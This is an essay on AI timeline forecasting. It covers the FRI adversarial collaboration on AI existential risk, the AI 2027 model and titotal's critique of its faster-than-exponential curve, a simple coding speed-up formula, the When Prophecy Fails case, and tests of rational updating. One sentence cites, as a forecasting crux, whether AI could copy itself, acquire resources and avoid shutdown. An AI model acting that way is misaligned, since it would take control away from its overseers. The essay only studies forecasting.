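Patel had just moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel attributes the change to three months of debating people and watching AI progress in fields where answers can be checked. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for help with the research and writing. Patel encountered the evidence, the arguments and the people making them over the same period, and so may be unable to say how much each contributed.

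Funders have also offered prizes for arguments that could change their minds. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker that Bankman-Fried financed, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly shift its probabilities about AI. FTX collapsed soon afterwards, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy ran its own contest with $225,000 in prizes. This made criticism profitable for a few people, but a prize is paid only once, and a critic who needs a salary the next year may still have to apply to the same funders.

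### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that long discussions between opponents in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament did not bring their views on AI closer together. The discussions should have done so if people held their views mainly because they had never heard a good case against them. Some readers suspected that the participants had argued too little or misunderstood one another. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

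*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were people the organizers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The organizers found them with help from the wider EA community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

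Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each summarized the other's views. With the organizers' help, participants also collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
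|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Even this small change had little to do with persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

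The sceptics were just as hard to move as the concerned group, whose 20% a critic might see as dogma. If each group had thought the other as reliable as itself and averaged the two opening medians, both would have finished near 12.5%. The final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group is badly wrong about the danger, and the study can't show which. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

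The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result may exaggerate how stubborn forecasters are in general. Scholars in other fields don't often concede either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The stalemate over AI is therefore weak evidence that belief in its dangers is unusually resistant to argument.

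The groups agreed much more about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So a few months after ChatGPT appeared, sceptical superforecasters also saw powerful AI as a matter of when rather than whether, which suggests that Newport's shift was not peculiar to rationalists. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

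Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to differences in broader outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Neither outlook is easy to test by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

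Members of each group also had reasons to make the same errors as one another. The concerned participants came largely through one network, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters who may have learned the same habits from the same kinds of questions. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, eleven people's forecasts provide less information than two independent forecasts. The apparent consensus among the sceptics would then be weakened as much as the one among the concerned.

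One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this mostly reflects trust, since if people with good judgement have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important. Deferring to them is reasonable for any one forecaster, but if everyone waits for respected colleagues to update first, a whole group can keep an outdated estimate long after its members have seen the evidence against it.

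## Where personal judgement enters a numerical forecast

Readers can examine each input to a published model for the effects of hope, fear and deference. The best-known example accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence about a year later.

The team set the story's date before it finished its timelines model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI already did most things well except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those. Moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team used the model mainly to explain its reasoning.

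Someone who already has a date in mind can build a model that produces it. Having the date first doesn't show that they built the model to match it, since people often use a calculation to check a hunch. But the check is useful only if the calculation could have given a very different answer, which depends on its inputs.

### From coding tasks to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI that does the company's coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs.

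The simpler of their two methods uses time horizons, which METR measures by giving AI agents coding tasks and timing skilled people on the same tasks. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Horizons had been doubling fairly steadily, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* that a straight line is a great place to start. They counted the doublings between the current horizon and the one a superhuman coder would need, multiplied that number by the time per doubling, and made some adjustments.

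| Input | Value in April 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Time per doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, after weighing measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years). Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings get faster | Lifland: 45%. Jurkovic: 40% | Judgement |
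| How much faster, if they do | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Judgement |
| How much a superhuman coder speeds up AI progress | Lifland: 8.5 times. Jurkovic: 5.5 times | Judgement |
| Extra time to make it fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, informed by price trends |

The brackets give ranges that the forecasters thought 80% likely to contain the true value. A computer drew values from these ranges thousands of times and calculated a date each time, and the spread of dates became the forecast.

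Only the current horizon is measured directly. The doubling time is partly empirical, but METR's data gave 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024, so the forecasters had to decide how much weight to give the recent speed-up. Nobody had data on the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the two forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about 80. Jurkovic estimated about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland estimated 20,000, which is a little over 16. At a steady 4.5 months each, the doublings alone would take 45 months with Jurkovic's figure and 73 with Lifland's.

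Lifland put more weight on their other method. It starts from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each ability AI would still lack, such as handling a huge codebase or working without constant feedback. The forecasters estimated each of these times in months and gave their reasons, but they based many of the numbers on intuition. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

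### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Titotal's main target was the assumption that growth could be faster than exponential. In an exponential trend every doubling takes the same time. In the faster version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. The time for n doublings is

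total time = t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

where t is the length of the first doubling and d is the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before, here 0.9. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds t / (1 − d), which is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs.

This cuts the gap between the two forecasters from 28 months to 8, because reaching Jurkovic's 250 hours takes about 29 months and reaching Lifland's 20,000 hours takes about 37. The starting point also matters little. Titotal pointed out that if the AI of 2025 could only manage tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the horizon would still become infinite on the same date. With steady doubling, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years.

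This curve depends almost entirely on t and d. In April 2025, every simulation that used it set d to 0.9, meaning that each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45, and with a 15% reduction it would be 30. The forecasters had offered reasons why doublings might get faster, such as a feeling that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, but they had no particular reason for choosing 10%. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider who ran the code set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because it "seemed pretty sus".

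In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters conceded that their thinking on this point had been underdeveloped and that they had spent little time comparing curves. But they now thought that faster-than-exponential growth had deserved more than 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also argued that later doublings should need less progress, because very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that transfer easily from one long task to another.

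They had a good answer to titotal's objection about the nanoseconds. If doublings get faster because AI is becoming more capable, an AI with a far shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, and titotal had changed only the horizon. With that correction the curve is no longer absurd, but the correction doesn't supply a value for d.

The argument from infinite horizons assumes that people can build superintelligence with a finite amount of computing power. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, though the forecasters acknowledge that this point could be years away. A belief about superintelligence therefore enters the calculation as a premise about the shape of the growth curve. The premise is fairly modest, since it is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2100, but combined with d = 0.9 from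 the start it produces a date in the 2020s.

Lifland later tested the curve's shape against his own intuitions by estimating how hard each doubling would be compared with the others, without knowing what his answers would imply. Judging by those answers, the model's doublings speed up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other curves, found none that fit better and was as simple, and kept the same one with d at about 0.92. In the 2025 model, that small change alone would have delayed the infinite horizon by 11 months.

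The assumption still had a large effect in the AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). Kokotajlo reported that assuming steady doubling would move his date for an Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the date would be 2030. Assuming steady doubling would therefore delay his forecast by five years or one, depending on which period's trend he extended.

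### Errors that mostly made the date earlier

Titotal also ran the model backwards to check whether it gave sensible results for the past few years. It implied that AI assistance had made AI research in the early 2020s slower than it would have been without AI. Lifland traced this to a bug. He had meant the code to give a speed-up of 1.87 halfway from a speed-up of 1.1 to one of 8.5, but it gave 3.06. As a result, AI accelerated its own development too early in the model. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later.

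Other criticisms concerned presentation. A graph on the AI 2027 website showed a curve that the model hadn't produced, and two team members had publicly compared new AI results with it. The forecasters apologized, but noted that this curve was steeper in 2025 than the model's own, so using the right one would have made the new results look like stronger support for their forecast. Titotal also found that the code never used the curve the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores. They had looked at the fit and then picked dates by judgement, and they agreed they should have explained this better. They dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

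The group paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, who had suggested other changes. With all the corrections, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and his colleagues call such revisions normal in a young field.

If forecasters make innocent mistakes, about half should make the date too early and half too late. Here the bug made the date too early. Failing to allow for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out also made it too early, by 13 months in the same method. An argument about shorter delays before release, which the forecasters have since withdrawn, and a slip in Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI would become fast and cheap also favoured early dates. Only small corrections moved the date earlier.

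One would expect that pattern if people checked late dates more carefully than early ones, but also if critics who think the dates are too early looked hardest for errors that made them early. Lifland seems unlikely to have been protecting an early date, because he had already moved his personal forecast to 2030, later than either model's median, when he suspected that the models had flaws he hadn't found.

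The December model allowed for these problems and several others. Its median date for the same superhuman coder was about five years later than the old method's when both assumed faster-than-exponential growth. The group attributed about two of those years to AI having less effect on AI research before full automation, and one to counting the computing power that experiments need. It said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. It also warned that only some of the model's many inputs came from data and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

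Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but the new model gave a later date. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's date. This is some evidence that the calculation could outweigh the belief, at least in his case. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

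### A forecast from three numbers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a much simpler calculation, in which the role of judgement is easier to see. It predicts the Automated Coder from the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the calculation tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

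months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months, and the speed-up corresponding to an Automated Coder at 20x. AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028.

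The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Target | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |

Some evidence supports each estimate of the current speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4x. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a compromise between a measurement with a selection effect and the opinions of people who work for an AI company.

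The doubling time depends even more on those employees' estimates, which rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above 1x doubled about 3.6 times, or once every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower, and deferring to them made his forecast six months later.

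Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time. Suppose staff always report three times AI's true contribution. If the reported contribution rose from 0.25 to 3, the true contribution rose from about 0.08 to 1, and both grew twelvefold. The doubling time would be wrong only if the exaggeration was increasing, which is possible in a company where enthusiasm for AI is growing.

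The target matters least because the formula uses its logarithm. Raising it from 20x to 40x adds one doubling, or about five months. Errors in the doubling time matter more because the forecast wait is proportional to it, so using half the true value halves the wait.

A forecaster could shift the date without choosing any number that looks strange. Adjusting each of Kokotajlo's inputs by 10% towards an earlier date (a speed-up of 2.2x, a doubling time of 4.5 months and a target of 18x) cuts the wait to 17 months. Adjusting each by 10% the other way raises it to 26 months. Using more of the evidence widens the range, from about 9 months (4x now, doubling every 3.5 months) to about 66 months (1.2x now, doubling every 10 months).

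Bias of this kind can easily move the forecast by a few years, but it is much harder for it to move the forecast by decades. A forecaster who kept Kokotajlo's other two inputs would need a doubling time of more than three years to get a date of 2040. That is about eleven times the corrected figure from Anthropic's surveys. Anyone who expects such a late date would do better to dispute the assumption of steady doubling than the inputs.

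The full model can also forecast the Automated Coder from time horizons or from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the group admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the simple speed-up model's results before he set his speed-up inputs.

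This precaution prevents people from adjusting an input until they get the answer they want. But someone who has worked on these forecasts for years can still sense that a 3-month doubling time gives a forecast of 2027 and a 10-month one gives 2030. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods, so their errors are probably correlated and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

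Judgement enters again after the calculation. A third forecaster's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but the forecaster thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The group also said in August that its dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects regulation should therefore give later dates, even with the same inputs.

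### How to limit the freedom

Forecasters could publish their inputs, with a date, before running the calculation. Lifland did something close to this when he estimated how hard each doubling would be, but readers have only his word that he didn't know what his estimates implied. A stricter version would have a colleague add a secret number of months to every result until the inputs were final, so that nobody could adjust them to get a preferred year.

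It would also help to settle in advance what will count as new evidence. Kokotajlo's inputs imply a speed-up of 3x in January 2027 and 5x the following June. If he named the survey or experiment he would use to test those figures, he would have less room to choose one later that favours his forecast.

Outsiders can also set the inputs. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch to estimate the gaps used in their second method. Excluding time horizons, Lifland's median estimates of the gaps add up to about 25 months and FutureSearch's to about 62. For the gap of working without constant feedback, Lifland estimated 6 months, Jurkovic 3 and FutureSearch 18. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

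That difference of four or five years is perhaps the best available measure of how much the choice of forecaster mattered. It doesn't show that the insiders were biased, because the outsiders may have known less about AI or been too cautious. FutureSearch also used a method that Lifland and Jurkovic had designed, and Lifland's estimate of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, so the gap might have been wider if FutureSearch had chosen its own. The insiders deserve credit for printing the later date in the same table as their own.

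Published sensitivity ranges let readers see for themselves how the result changes with each input. In May 2025 Lifland also listed the effect of every change he had made. But a range covers only the inputs that vary. The first 2025 simulations kept d fixed at 0.9, so even their widest ranges did not reflect any uncertainty about it. When Lifland let d vary in May, the median moved by only a month. This is weak evidence for the original value, because varying d around 0.9 spreads out the dates without testing whether 0.9 was the right centre.

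Past data can rule out some choices too. Lifland rejected a d of 0.7 partly because it fitted earlier AI progress poorly. But the data points are few and noisy, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked that part of the critique enough to say it would have suited their own blog.

### Sceptics choose their inputs too

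A sceptic could put a current speed-up of 1.2x, a doubling time of 10 months and a target of 32x into Kokotajlo's formula and get 73 months, or September 2032. The speed-up is from METR's study and the target is from the group's own full model, so the sceptic could defend these inputs about as well as Kokotajlo could defend his. They are just as open to bias, because the sceptic could have picked each number for the later date it gives.

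A sceptic has even more freedom in choosing the shape of the curve. Many technologies improve quickly and then level off. If AI's coding speed-up levels off at 10x, it will never reach 20x, whatever the current speed-up and doubling time are. Choosing this shape guarantees that no date will ever come, just as the curve that titotal criticized guarantees an early one. Neither side can settle the matter with the data it has, because in the early years growth that will level off looks much like growth that won't.

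The RE-Bench forecast included a choice of this kind. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and counted a score of 1.5 as beating the benchmark. If they had assumed a ceiling of 1.4, the same method would have predicted that AI would never beat it. When titotal used a computer to fit the ceiling to the data, the resulting curve had already nearly levelled off in early 2025, which titotal didn't believe either.

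Kokotajlo gives the example of a sceptical analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. Sanders's median estimate was that running AI able to transform the economy would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4 needed, or at least a hundred million times as much. Kokotajlo told Sanders he thought this was far too high. If the cost of running AI fell tenfold every year, this estimate alone would add eight to ten years to a forecast. The forecasters also say that an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which influenced theirs, gave a date of about 2040 because some of its inputs were badly wrong, and that correcting them moves the date to about 2030.

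Titotal declined to offer a rival model, and advised people to choose plans that would work out tolerably however AI develops. That avoids false precision, and titotal was right that impressive graphs can make guesses look like measurements. But Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. His example was deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is acting as if it were far away, while avoiding every expensive commitment would mean acting as if it could be close.

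## What forecasters do when predicted dates pass

Critics look at what forecasters do after a predicted date passes, as well as how they choose their inputs. They have in mind a pattern in which the predicted event doesn't happen and believers become more certain. If AI forecasters behave like this, they won't correct their views when predictions fail, and readers would have good reason to ignore their next date.

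### The flood of December 1954

The pattern comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

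According to the book, the group made little effort to win converts before the flood was due. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a "Christmas message" saying that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group had been turning most reporters away, but now it contacted the press. Festinger used the episode to introduce his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have companions who share it, may ease that discomfort by persuading others instead of admitting the mistake.

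The book's account is now in serious doubt. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. The psychologists reported that apparently none printed the letter, but a magazine ran it in September and a sequel in October. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as a sign of new zeal.

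The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they described. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had cut every tie and could not let himself doubt, and his reply became a famous example of dissonance. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the Christmas message. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

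The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prediction or the Christmas message in them.

### What survives of the pattern

Kelly shows that this group soon stopped believing in the flood and that it is poor evidence for a surge in recruiting. In an earlier review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Kelly found that when a group's prophecy failed, the most common outcome was the end of the group. Scholars had thought otherwise partly because groups that survive are easier to find and study than those that dissolved. The same bias could affect impressions of AI forecasters, since people who predicted AGI by 2010 and then left the field no longer attract attention.

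The wider theory of cognitive dissonance has more support than the book. The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author argue in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that Festinger expected belief to intensify only under five conditions, and never said that the belief would last forever. They cite an experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed more strongly that he was. Results for other predictions are mixed. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that they would move further when they had more choice about writing it, but the study found no significant difference.

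Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly paid too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed. Kelly had already argued that only belief in the flood itself should count, which is a fair test of the 1956 book. For AI forecasts, though, the wider belief matters more. The Laugheads gave up one prediction but accepted another of the same kind, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer on a date from a different psychic.

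It can be rational to replace a failed date with a new one. Suppose that in 2001 someone gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2010, a 40% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, only the last two possibilities remain, so the forecaster should lower the chance that it will ever arrive from 90% to 80%. The missed date is only weak evidence against superintelligence ever arriving. But it is also evidence about the forecaster's judgement, and should make the forecaster and everyone else less confident in the next date.

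The ways Martin's group responded to its failed prediction are better warning signs than a new date alone. Martin denied having expected what she had predicted. Laughead reinterpreted the prediction, suggesting that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The Christmas message credited the group with preventing the disaster. Each response recast the failure as something else, and readers can check whether AI forecasters do the same.

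Rationalists had also relied on the story. Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" used it to explain how a group can become more fervent when its doubters leave, even if nobody who stays becomes more convinced. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that Kelly's findings should affect that essay too. The mechanism is still plausible without the example, because a group's average conviction rises when its least convinced members leave.

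### The record of moved dates

Yudkowsky's early forecasts are the clearest failures. He had expected his own team to build, around 2010, an AI that would surpass humans, but those years passed without one. By then he had gone from hoping for superintelligence to fearing it, a change that affected his view of what it would do more than his belief that it would arrive.

Yudkowsky now objects to people exchanging predicted dates, and has compared timelines to astrological signs. Saying "I don't know" can be the most honest answer. But one critic told him that his other remarks implied a median of about 2028 to 2030 for AI able to destroy humanity. The critic cited his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which runs to 2030, and a comment suggesting that young children might not live to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky had also told Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose model pointed to about 2050, that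 if he had to name a direction, he would say her timelines were too long. A forecaster who gives only hints is hard to hold to account, because supporters can remember only the hints that come true.

Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept the same date since 1999, when he predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029. That date has not yet passed, so he has had no failure to explain. But it is a little strange that the date hasn't changed. The evidence about AI has been encouraging in some periods and discouraging in others over those 27 years, and one would expect a forecaster who followed it closely to move at least a little. If AI does match human intelligence by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the prediction, but that won't show that he was weighing the evidence along the way.

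Kokotajlo has moved his dates both later and earlier. When his team began writing AI 2027, his median was close to that year. After publication his dates moved later, and his median for the Automated Coder reached late 2029, mostly because the team improved its model. In early 2026 he brought it forward to mid 2028. In August it moved slightly earlier again, after the group added forecasts based on coding speed-ups and company revenue.

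By 27 November he expected still faster progress. In the discussion with Erdil that Patel hosted, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though he allowed that it could be 2028 or 2029. Full automation of research is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so unless he was speaking loosely, his date for the Automated Coder must now also be in 2027, which is roughly where he began.

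Over two years he revised his forecast in both directions, which doesn't fit the picture of a believer who keeps postponing the same event. A critic could still suspect that he moved away from 2027 because of the evidence and back toward it because of his convictions. His stated reasons count against this, though not decisively. One of them is a rule he can apply without reinterpreting the evidence each time. He writes a detailed scenario of how he expects AI to develop, waits, measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and adjusts the remaining dates to match. In August this comparison suggested an Automated Coder in mid-2027, earlier than his model did, but he moved his median by only one month because of it.

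The title *AI 2027* will cause trouble if 2027 ends without superintelligence. One team member has since said that the story was obviously a scenario and not a confident prediction. That sounds like Martin's denial that she had expected a saucer, except that the team had said the same about the story on its website when it was published, so readers don't have to take the team's word for it. Kokotajlo also concedes that another title on the team's list, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

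A more serious problem is that in August the group made its dates conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI down and the dates pass, the group can fairly say the condition was not met. But almost any year will contain some delay to blame, and safety advocates could even credit their own warnings for it, as Martin's followers credited their light. The group could prevent this by listing now which laws or pauses would count as a slowdown and how many months each would add.

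Forecasts have also shifted across the whole field. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in EA, reports that timelines shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025. Scepticism followed later in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. According to the article, AI itself became a bit more useful every month throughout. If that is right, opinion has swung much more than the technology, which suggests that people were overreacting to each piece of news.

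### A test for honest revision

Outsiders can check the pattern of a forecaster's revisions, though they can rarely judge whether the forecaster interpreted each piece of evidence correctly. A forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be higher should raise the estimate today. A sound forecaster's revisions should therefore average zero, and nobody should be able to predict their direction.

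Forecasters can keep postponing their dates without being biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, so the average date is 2031.5. There is a 90% chance that 2027 passes without AGI, which moves the average to 2032, half a year later. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which moves the date four and a half years earlier. The expected revision is zero, since 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.1 × 4.5, but the forecaster will probably have to postpone the date at the end of the first year.

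Even a forecast that always puts AGI 20 years away can be consistent. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, whatever has happened so far, will always give a median of about 20 years. But this view implies that decades of research have brought AGI no closer, which few people who published such dates would accept.

The size of the revisions matters too. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test for any question with a yes-or-no answer. If p is the forecaster's probability, uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a forecaster who updates correctly,

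average movement = average fall in uncertainty

People who change their minds should, on average, be learning something. Those who change their views a lot without becoming more certain are probably overreacting, while those who become certain after changing their views too little are probably ignoring evidence.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will have an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. The initial uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Halfway through that period, a test result should move a sound forecaster to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, and at the end of 2028 everyone learns the answer. The first revision adds 0.3², or 0.09, to movement. If the forecaster is at 80%, the final revision has an 80% chance of being 0.2, which adds 0.04, and a 20% chance of being 0.8, which adds 0.64. It therefore adds 0.16 on average, and the average is the same if the forecaster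 is at 20%. Total movement averages 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty.

The table shows what happens if two other forecasters see the same test result and react too much or too little.

| Forecaster | Estimate after a good or bad result | Average movement | Compared with 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% or 20% | 0.25 | Equal |
| Overreacts | 95% or 5% | 0.385 | 54% too much |
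| Barely reacts | 55% or 45% | 0.225 | 10% too little |

These are averages, so one person's path proves little. In one case out of five, the sound forecaster goes from 50% to 80% and then to 0%, or from 50% to 20% and then to 100%. Movement is then 0.73, almost three times the average, though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. For someone who starts at 50%, movement would have to exceed 2.07 before Augenblick and Rabin could conclude from a single path, with 95% confidence, that the person was irrational. Swinging from 20% to 80% and back three times would just exceed that threshold.

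Their test is even worse at detecting the fault that critics mostly allege in AI forecasters, which is refusing to respond to evidence. A single series of forecasts that barely moves can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because sometimes there is little to learn until the end. The test could therefore miss a dogmatic forecaster even though it could catch one whose forecasts swing wildly. Detecting dogmatism takes many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the averages only when a set of forecasts has a total movement of at least 3, which would take about twelve questions that start at 50% and are eventually resolved.

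Kokotajlo's changing medians can't be tested this way. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person who is uncertain enough about the quantity. Moving a date from 2027 to late 2029 and back would be a large change for someone who had been sure of the date to within a few months, but a small one for someone whose range ran from 2026 to 2060. To run the test, readers would need the probability he gave at every update for a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder arriving by the end of 2028.

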